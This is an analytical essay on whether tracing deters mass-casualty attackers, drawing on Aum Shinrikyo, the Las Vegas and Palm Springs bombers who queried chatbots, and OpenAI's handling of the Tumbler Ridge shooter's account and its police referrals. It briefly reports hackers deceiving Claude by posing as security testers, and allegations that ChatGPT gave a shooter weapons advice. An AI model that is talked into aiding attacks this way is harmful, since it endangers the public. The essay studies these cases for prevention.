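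Many large suppliers already keep such records voluntarily, but a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned that others may not. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that followed its rules, which included keeping records. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the way forward since then as uncertain. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would make screening of orders and customers compulsory (The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

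Incomplete coverage would do least to deter the most careful attackers. If 80 per cent of suppliers kept records, a customer who chose one at random would have an 80 per cent chance of leaving a trace, but an attacker who looked for a supplier that kept no records might have almost no chance of leaving one. A law in one country would also leave foreign suppliers free to sell without records.

If the FBI's account is right, suppliers' records would not have helped it in 2001, because the attacker used bacteria that a laboratory already held. To trace such an insider, investigators need the laboratory's records of who had access to the organism and when.

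## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that sought mass death and feared the police

The sender of the anthrax letters apparently hoped to keep living an ordinary life, so a high risk of being traced might have stopped him. That risk seems less likely to stop a sect that expects the world to end and places an enormous value, B, on mass killing. The best-documented group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) studied the sect's weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They interviewed several members, including some on death row.

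### A sect with worldly aims

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a small yoga school in 1984 and turned it into a religion with himself as its guru. By the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members, nearly 400 of whom had cut ties with their families and given the sect everything they owned. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost badly. That April, according to a Tokyo District Court judgment (2004), he told more than 20 senior members that the sect would spread a bacterial poison around the world. He presented the killing as a form of salvation. Members grew a culture and sprayed it at several places in and around Tokyo, but it killed nobody.

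Asahara also wanted power. The presiding judge called the sect's crimes "a plot to seize control of Japan in the name of religious salvation", according to The Independent's *Japanese cult leader sentenced to death*. He had to stay alive and out of prison to rule the country, so his S, the loss he would suffer if punished, was well above zero.

Fear of exposure motivated some of the sect's earliest murders. In February 1989, members strangled a follower who wanted to leave. Asahara was angry that the man had threatened his life and feared the man would reveal the sect's cover-up of an accidental death. That November, members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge at the family's home, but the police did not solve the case until 1995.

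### From Matsumoto to the Tokyo subway

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released nerve gas next to a residence for judges in Matsumoto because they expected the judges to rule against the sect in a lawsuit. Japan's Ministry of Justice reports in *Other Violent Incidents* that the attack killed eight people and injured about 140.

The police first suspected an innocent local resident, a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), an inquiry into the sect, notes that nothing in his house could have caused the poisoning.

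The evidence soon began to point to Aum. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the most senior police official who oversaw the investigation. By August 1994, the police knew that one of the injured judges was hearing a case about the sect, and that a company linked to Aum had bought chemicals suitable for making the gas. They had also found the gas mentioned in an Aum newsletter from before the attack. In the autumn, after a complaint about fumes near an Aum commune, they took soil samples there, and on 16 November their laboratory found traces of the gas.

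The police did not raid the commune for another 18 weeks. They feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency. They also wanted to use Tokyo detectives, who had no jurisdiction because they knew of no crime by the sect in Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues add that no Japanese law then banned making poison gas, so the police needed evidence of a specific killing, assault or kidnapping.

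On 28 February 1995, Aum members kidnapped a notary's clerk in Tokyo to find out where his sister, a follower, was hiding. He died the next day from the anaesthetic they gave him. Fingerprints linked a member to the kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for 22 March.

The sect found out about the planned police raid. According to Kakimi's book, six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, and one of them may have warned it. On 18 March, Asahara and his aides discussed an attack. Two days later, members released nerve gas on five trains heading for the government district, where the police have their headquarters. The Ministry of Justice counts 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries, and later counts include a fourteenth death. The police carried out the raid on 22 March as planned. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

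### Concealment in January, an attack in March

Fear of discovery had influenced the sect's actions for months. In July 1994, neighbours of the commune complained about a smell. The police came, but the sect refused to let them in. It then apparently destroyed the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate staff suggest that losing this vehicle, the sect's only tested means of releasing the gas, may have affected its choice of target and method in Tokyo.

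According to the FCCJ, Japan's foreign correspondents' club, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the soil findings on its front page on 1 January 1995. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told Danzig and colleagues that he did not sleep for three days while destroying the sect's nerve gas and other illegal chemicals. Other members hid documents and equipment and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance to the gas factory. The work continued until the end of February.

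Nakagawa had kept some of the ingredients, however, and in March the sect hurriedly used them to make a new batch, which was about half as potent as the gas used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the subway attack would have been deadlier if the sect had not destroyed its earlier stock.

The threat of discovery therefore led the sect to destroy most of its nerve gas in January, but in March it led the sect to use what it could still make. A likely reason is that in January the sect could still hope the police would find nothing. By 18 March, it knew the police were coming, and hiding evidence would not stop them.

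Fairly strong evidence indicates that the expected raid hastened the attack. The court found that Asahara and his aides thought the attack would thwart the raid, according to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. The Senate staff learnt that Japanese police also had evidence of this motive. The leaders reportedly hoped to delay the searches and gain time to flee or destroy evidence. The two days of preparation and the choice of trains near police headquarters fit that account.

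The sect's wider purpose is less certain. Members who described the planning had reason to blame Asahara, since many were facing long sentences or execution. The defence argued that his followers had acted on their own initiative, but the judges rejected this. The Japan Times Weekly's *The guru's role in murder* (2004) criticised the trial for largely failing to explain why the sect committed its crimes. Danzig and colleagues think the sect also wanted to confirm Asahara's prophecies and start a seizure of power. The court found that the sect had built its factory to kill people on a huge scale, so the raid probably explains the date of the attack better than it explains why the sect wanted to carry one out.

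### Why expecting arrest can hasten an attack

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) point out in *Deterring Terrorism* that deterrence involves an offer as well as a threat, because the adversary has to believe that holding back will lead to a better outcome. By 18 March 1995, the police were making the sect no such offer, because they intended to raid it whether or not it attacked.

The leaders also had little to fear from punishment for the new attack, because several could already expect a death sentence for the Sakamoto or Matsumoto murders. In the formula, S for one more attack was close to zero, even though they had a great deal to lose from being caught.

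A group in this position has to choose between attacking now and waiting until it is better prepared. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds now, q₂ the chance that it succeeds later, and a the chance that the police stop the group in the meantime. If the preparation costs are the same and the group can attack only once, it does better to attack now when

q₁ > (1 − a)·q₂

Suppose that q₁ is 0.2 and q₂ is 0.6. If the group thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being arrested before it is ready, waiting gives it a 0.54 chance of success, so it waits. If it thinks the chance of arrest is 80 per cent, waiting gives it only a 0.12 chance of success, less than the 0.2 from attacking now, so it attacks now. The group switches from waiting to attacking when a, the chance of arrest, passes two-thirds.

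Better tracing can therefore lead an attacker to strike sooner if he learns that investigators have identified him and has time to act before they arrest him. An attacker who lives where the police can't reach him has less reason to hurry. Aum shows that tracing can have this effect, but a single case can't show how often it does.

The hurried attack may still have killed fewer people than a later one would have. Nakagawa believed that the sect would have mass-produced nerve gas within a few years. But a raid in November 1994, when the police first had the laboratory result, might have prevented the subway attack. The raid would also have been risky, because the sect still had its stronger gas then.

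Providers of hosted AI models face a similar timing problem. A provider that suspends the account of someone planning a mass killing warns him that somebody has noticed. If the police need weeks to find him, he may attack with whatever he already has. The provider should still refuse his dangerous requests, but it could contact the police at once and let them advise on when to close the account. A refusal is less of a warning than a suspension, because models also refuse many harmless requests.

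### How much the sect had to fear

Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened Aum's commitment to chemical and biological weapons, but police attention did change its tactics. Neighbours once complained about a smell and the police came to ask questions, so the sect abruptly stopped spraying bacteria and took the equipment apart.

But this does not show that the sect was impossible to deter, because for most of its history it had little reason to expect arrest. The police had failed to solve the Sakamoto murders and had suspected the wrong man in Matsumoto. Japanese experts told the Senate staff that official inaction had deluded the sect into thinking it was invincible. Its leaders may have ignored the threat of punishment because they thought the chances of being traced (t) and then caught (r) were low.

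An earlier episode suggests that pressure might have had more effect if it had come sooner. In autumn 1990, the police arrested several senior members over a land purchase and searched Aum's premises throughout the country, while the sect was trying to build a plant for another chemical weapon. The sect had abandoned the plan by August 1991, and Asahara did not talk about such weapons for about a year after that. But the judgment does not attribute the pause to the police, and the sect may simply have failed to build the plant.

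The pause might also have been what Trager and Zagorcheva call temporary deterrence, in which a group holds back while it prepares for a larger attack. They point out that this can still help a government by giving it more time to act against the group. The police did not use that time against Aum, and Asahara raised the subject of weapons again in late 1992.

### Members with something to lose

A terrorist group also depends on people who may be easier to deter than its leader. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002), a RAND study, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins describe terrorism as the work of a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, people who arrange supplies, foot soldiers, religious or ideological figures and the wider population that supports them. But they did not think deterrence was enough, and called the concept "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism.

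Trager and Zagorcheva are more hopeful about deterring financiers. A financier may sympathise with a group without wanting to die for it, and he may have a business and a family to lose. Governments cannot find every financier in advance, but after a large attack they can devote enough resources to trace the money. If they do so consistently, other financiers may be afraid to contribute.

Trager and Zagorcheva also recommend punishing people early in the preparations, when success is still uncertain. Suppose a helper values a successful attack at 100. At the start, the plan has a 5 per cent chance of success, so his expected gain is 5. If he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, any punishment worse than 50 will deter him. Just before the attack, when the chance of success is 50 per cent, the punishment would have to be worse than 500. But early preparations are often the hardest to detect.

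Governments can threaten a group's political aims as well as its members. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and US governments accommodated some of its aims as long as it did not cooperate with al-Qaeda or its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. The front had a reason to comply because it cared more about its own region than about a worldwide war. No government could have made a similar bargain over Asahara's wish to destroy Tokyo and rule Japan.

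It could have threatened Aum's legal status as a religion, which gave the sect tax advantages and some protection from state interference. But threatening something a group values can lead it to silence witnesses. Aum had already hidden the accidental death in 1988, partly because the news could have damaged its application for religious status, and a year later it murdered Sakamoto for threatening its reputation and its election campaign.

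Aum also had few independent helpers to threaten. Its money came largely from believers, it bought chemicals through its own front companies, and its leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves. A group like al-Qaeda, with outside donors and allies, would offer more people to threaten. Even then, Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterring particular people weakens a group only if it has trouble replacing them.

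Some members of Aum put their own interests first. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the men who killed the Sakamoto family, ran off with $1.5 million of the sect's money in 1990 and later demanded part of it in return for his silence. But he could have faced the death penalty if he had gone to the police. The sect used the state's threat of punishment to keep its members quiet. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, an aide had read to the killers from the criminal law, which prescribed the death penalty.

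Governments can weaken that hold by offering leniency to people who come forward. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who released gas on one of the subway trains, confessed after his arrest and received a life sentence instead of the death penalty. An offer of leniency might have saved lives if it had persuaded a member to talk before the attack.

### If AI agents do the helpers' work

AI agents could leave governments with fewer people to deter. A group that uses agents to do research, write software or move money needs fewer specialists and assistants, so it has fewer people who might refuse to take part, quit or inform the police. This argument is speculative, and no study appears to have tested it on groups planning mass killings.

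A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers could matter. If each of ten helpers has a separate 10 per cent chance of informing the police, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With only two helpers, it falls to 0.19. Better tracing might not make up for the difference if it starts only after an attack.

Danzig and colleagues' findings support part of the argument. Aum kept its weapons work within a small circle of trusted members, which protected the secret but limited the skills it could draw on. The head of its biological programme, for example, had trained with viruses but was working with bacteria. The group could not easily ask an outsider why its efforts kept failing. An AI agent could give such a group a second opinion without another person learning about the plan.

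Hacking cases such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign suggest that AI agents can let attackers operate with fewer people, though the alleged ringleader in Seoul still relied on accomplices for the extortion. Neither case shows that needing fewer helpers made the attackers harder to deter.

A chemical or biological attack also requires somebody to obtain materials, run equipment and take the weapon to its target. Aum repeatedly failed at practical tasks even though some members had good scientific training. AI agents might help with planning and explanations long before they could replace the people who do this physical work, so a group might still need suppliers and assistants whom the police could find.

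Human helpers were not a dependable safeguard in Aum either. About 100 members eventually worked at its gas factory. If each had independently had a 10 per cent chance of informing the police, at least one almost certainly would have. But many ordinary members knew little about the sect's crimes, and the sect killed people it suspected of spying. The police also failed to use warnings they had. A follower tipped them off about the Sakamoto murders, and in the autumn of 1994 the media received anonymous letters, possibly from a former member, that blamed Aum for the Matsumoto attack.

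The sect also dealt with doubts among the members closest to the violence. After Nakagawa became depressed over the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with recordings of sermons playing day and night. The sect's chief chemist said he first made a small amount of nerve gas because a superior told him that Aum needed to be able to detect an attack on itself. The GTG-1002 hackers deceived Claude in much the same way, by claiming to be testing their clients' defences.

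Whether an attacker is safer using an AI agent than a human specialist depends on where the model runs. Most of Aum's members did not alert the police, but the provider of a hosted model may. If a group runs an open-weight model privately, however, replacing a human specialist with an agent removes a possible informer without adding a provider who could report the group.

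## Suicidal attackers who had consulted chatbots

Aum's leader hoped to rule Japan, so he had to stay alive and out of prison. An attacker who plans to die has no such hopes, and no court can try him afterwards. In 2025, two American men who had asked chatbots about explosives died in their own bombings. Neither used an AI agent or killed anyone else. In February 2026, a young woman in Canada killed eight people and then herself, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account.

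### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, 37-year-old soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Police named Livelsberger the next day after finding a military ID in the vehicle, but were still waiting for DNA tests, according to Michigan Public's *Cybertruck driver had likely self-inflicted gunshot wound to the head, sheriff says* (2025).

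Within a week, Las Vegas police announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. He asked it about explosives on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device (MPR News (2025)). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had supplied only information that was already public (Catalini (2025), *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*). Both statements can be true, and neither establishes whether he could have built the device without the chatbot.

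On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and destroyed the clinic's building. Four bystanders were hospitalized and later discharged, according to the Long Beach Post. The FBI named him the next day. Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that it is best not to exist. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application showing that he had researched explosives in January, nearly four months before the attack.

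Investigators therefore identified both men within about a day, far faster than they solved the anthrax case. The chance of being traced, t in the deterrence formula, was close to 1. Both men could have expected this, since Livelsberger carried identification and Bartkus drove to the clinic himself.

### Punishment after death

For an attacker who may die, the threat of punishment counts only if he survives. If δ is the chance that he dies in the attack, the attack is worthwhile to him when

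q·B > C + (1 − δ)·t·r·S

With the figures from the first worked example (q·B = 50, C = 5, r = 0.9 and S = 200), an attacker who is sure to survive is deterred when t = 0.7. If he has a 95 per cent chance of dying, his expected cost at the same t is about 11, and perfect tracing would raise it to 14. Even perfect tracing would not deter him if he put his chance of dying above 75 per cent.

Many people who attack strangers in public expect to die. In 2022, the US National Institute of Justice summarised a database of American mass public shooters from 1966 to 2019, built by Jillian Peterson and James Densley. Thirty per cent of the shooters were suicidal before the attack, and another 39 per cent became suicidal during it. Among school pupils who carried out such shootings, 92 per cent were suicidal before or during the attack. The criminologist Adam Lankford has found that shooters who died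 had killed more people, on average, than those who survived.

These figures may overstate the problem for attacks that use AI agents. A gunman has to be where the police will soon arrive, so his chance of dying is high whether he wants to die or not. Someone who directs agents against a power grid can do it from home in another city, so he would die only if he separately chose to. People who are willing to die in a gunfight also may not be drawn to a crime that consists of months at a keyboard. But Bartkus's beliefs are a reason not to rely on this, because a person who thinks it best that nobody exists might be happy to die in a pandemic he caused.

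### Family, capture and fame

A suicidal attacker may still care what happens to other people. Between 2000 and 2005, Israel demolished the family homes of many Palestinian suicide bombers. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) compared districts over time and found that these demolitions reduced the number of suicide attacks soon afterwards. The effect faded within months and with distance from the demolitions. Demolitions justified by a house's location, rather than by anything its residents had done, increased attacks.

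The threat of demolition depended on tracing, because the army had to identify the bomber before it could find his parents. So identification can deter some people who expect to die. But the method punishes relatives who may be innocent, and international law forbids collective punishment. An Israeli military committee concluded in 2005 that the demolitions did more harm than good, and the army largely stopped them until 2014. A government that respects the law can rely only on the shame and grief that the attacker's family suffers once the attacker is identified. The prospect of this did not stop Livelsberger or Bartkus.

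The second exception is fear of being caught too early. Livelsberger also looked into how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. A document he left suggests that he believed someone was following him, the Review-Journal reports. This is odd behaviour for a man who expected to die within days and left notes explaining himself, unless he was afraid of being stopped. (He may also simply have been unwell.)

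Suppose that a is the chance that the police arrest him before the attack, and L is what he loses by being arrested alive. He goes ahead when

(1 − a)·q·B > C + a·L

An attacker who wants to keep his freedom might have an L of 200, in which case he gives up once a exceeds 0.18. Someone who means to die anyway has less freedom to lose, though prison would deprive him of the death he planned. If his L is 50, he gives up only once a exceeds 0.45. Tracing can therefore deter a suicidal attacker if it works during the preparations, which is much harder than identifying the driver of the truck afterwards. As with Aum, an attacker who thinks the police are closing in may attack sooner instead of giving up.

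For attackers who want fame, by contrast, being identified is a benefit. In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country, and people are more likely to take such a message seriously if they know a decorated soldier sent it. The FBI said Bartkus had tried to film his attack. In *Fame-seeking rampage shooters*, Lankford (2016) found that attackers who sought fame killed and wounded more people than other attackers did. For fame-seekers, S is negative, and faster identification only brings the reward sooner.

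Governments and newspapers can reduce that reward and still trace attackers, because the press can decline to print a name that the police have learned. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, New Zealand's prime minister refused to say the gunman's name. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even where that detail is available elsewhere (Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*). No evidence yet shows whether this discourages imitators. Admirers of past killers have their own websites, so the effect may be small.

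### The man charged after Palm Springs

An attacker who dies may have had help from someone who did not plan to die. According to Fox News, investigators found a phone at the scene in Palm Springs that led them to Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State. US prosecutors alleged that Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him large amounts of a chemical used in explosives and stayed at his house for two weeks while the two ran experiments in the garage.

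Four days after the bombing, Park flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and deported him to the United States, where the FBI arrested him at the airport in New York less than three weeks after the bombing. Prosecutors charged him with providing material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Park died in custody that June, so no court tested the allegations.

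If the allegations were true, r was close to 1 for Park even though Bartkus was beyond punishment. Suppliers like Park have years of freedom to lose, so a reliable record of tracing suppliers might deter some of them, but the case gives little reason to think it would have deterred Park. Prosecutors said that he shared Bartkus's views, and he tried to harm himself when Polish authorities confronted him, according to an FBI affidavit cited by the Los Angeles Times (2025). A supplier who shares the bomber's belief that it is best not to exist may be nearly as hard to deter as the bomber.

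Commercial suppliers are more promising targets for deterrence because they have businesses to protect. A company that sells chemicals may need only a rule about which orders to question and someone to call, rather than a deterrent.

### Plans revealed in advance

Suicidal attackers can still be stopped if they reveal their plans. Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 American mass public shooters in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* and found that 79 of them, or 46 per cent, had told somebody about their plans. Those who were suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to do so, so the researchers suggested that some were asking for help. Suicidal attackers may therefore be among the easiest to notice, even though punishment is least likely to deter them.

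*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study of 63 attackers, found that a similar share, 56 per cent, had revealed an intention to commit violence. Somebody had noticed worrying behaviour in nearly every case, but someone reported it to the police in only 41 per cent. Friends and relatives more often spoke to the person directly, and in over half of the cases at least one person who had noticed something did nothing.

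These studies include only people who went on to attack, so they cannot show how many people make similar threats and never act on them. That number is certainly much larger than the number who attack. The studies also concern shootings. Preparing a biological attack would probably take longer than buying a rifle, which leaves more time to accidentally reveal something, but a person capable of it might be more careful.

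Someone who has told no friend or relative about a planned attack may tell a chatbot, and the provider of a hosted model keeps a record. In Las Vegas, that record would have given the police very little to work with. Livelsberger asked his questions five days before the attack, he had no criminal history, and neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had been watching him. There was more time in Palm Springs, where nearly four months passed between the known research and the bombing.

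Providers have to find such people among an enormous number of harmless users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a mass killing. An automated system that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others would produce 45 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Novelists, students of history and people in despair would set off many of the false alarms, and somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to tell these users from the planners.

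### An account that OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life (DW).

OpenAI already knew about one of her accounts, as its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The flagged conversations had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Fortune (2026) reported that about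 a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a later investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which alleges that ChatGPT discussed violent fantasies with her and gave her advice about weapons in the months before the attack.

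Better tracing might have linked the second account to the first, but the failure in June 2025 had a different cause. The company already had the conversations and an account to give to the police, and its staff had read enough to ban the user. They lacked confidence that she would act, and perhaps a rule that let them call the police without that confidence. A referral might not have prevented the shooting, since the police would still have had to find a reason to intervene and then watch an 18-year-old for eight months.

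The ban on its own did little. She learned from it that the company had noticed her, but losing access to a chatbot is a trivial punishment. The ban also failed to deny her the chatbot, because she already had another account or later opened one.

### Changes to police referrals

In the February letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible some months earlier and would now refer the account it had banned in June. OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it sees a risk of imminent violence. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer.

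The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would also review cases it had flagged in the past and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The review could matter more than the new standard itself, because people OpenAI did not report under the old threshold might still be planning attacks.

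OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process at that time. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They refer the most serious cases for further investigation, where mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. The threshold therefore kept its old wording, but the amount of evidence reviewers need to meet it changed.

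OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many had led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how the total compared with earlier quarters. In one case that OpenAI cited, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

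The 200 referrals are hard to evaluate. The policy is probably worth the intrusion on the other 195 people if even five referrals stopped a killing. If none did, it has sent police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or having a terrible month. OpenAI has promised a first report on its safeguards in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing the figures that would settle the question.

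Referrals work by interdiction, catching users who wrongly believed that nobody was reading or who did not care. Once people know about referrals, some will stop confiding in hosted models. A few may give up their plans, but others will switch to an open-weight model on their own computer. Some people who would have talked themselves out of violence, or accepted a helpline number, may also keep quiet.

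Companies still decide for themselves when to call the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for reporting. The law professor Michael Geist is wary of expanding police reporting, and argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should instead be more open about how they make these decisions. The two ideas are compatible, since a legal threshold would be easier to set if outsiders knew which cases meet the companies' current thresholds.

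British Columbia is also trying to punish the provider, OpenAI, which can be sued even though the attacker is dead. In September 2026, the province announced a lawsuit in California against the company for failing to report the threats (the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026)). A large award would give every provider a reason to report more, but a company that has to pay for missed threats and not for false alarms will report far too much. The police could then miss an attacker like Van Rootselaar among several thousand harmless reports. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

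### The people whom nothing deters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. Most people would never have used one, but motives vary so much that some people would destroy a city or a civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that if a technology ever makes destruction on that scale easy enough, a civilisation that cannot stop them beforehand will probably be devastated, however well its laws deter everyone else.

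The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if nothing deterred them, and that the threat of being traced deters each of these people independently with the same probability. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − dⁿ

where d is the chance that the threat deters any one of them and n is the number who are both willing and able.

| People able to do it | Willing and able (n) | Chance of an attack if d = 0.95 | Chance of an attack if d = 0.99 |
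|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99% | 63% |

No criminal penalty is known to deter 99 per cent of the people who want to commit a crime. For people who intend to die, d may be close to zero. Limiting who is able to attack reduces n for suicidal people as well as for everyone else.

One reply is that people willing to cause mass destruction are seldom able to. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker had already argued that fears of a lone destroyer were misplaced, because a really devastating attack takes skill, time and usually other people, any of whom may fail or talk. The record so far supports Pinker. Livelsberger was a special forces soldier with a truck full of fuel and fireworks, and he barely damaged the hotel. Aum had money, scientists and years to prepare, but its biological attacks failed. Bostrom's argument, however,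 concerns what happens when the skill is no longer necessary, and AI agents are meant to replace skilled people. Pinker's argument therefore depends on agents remaining unable to supply the missing competence.

Another objection is to Bostrom's remedy. He thinks a world with such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing, and imagines everyone wearing a device that records what they do and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He acknowledges that a government could use this system to make itself impossible to remove. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is more likely than an easily made doomsday weapon should reject the system. Vaccines, secure software and limits on the most dangerous models also reduce what an attacker can do, and they don't require watching everyone else.

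Partial deterrence still has value because it can delay the first attempt. If it cut the expected rate of attempts from one a year to one every ten years, the average wait for the first would rise from one year to ten. Ten years is long enough to develop a vaccine or replace insecure software, if someone uses the time to do so.
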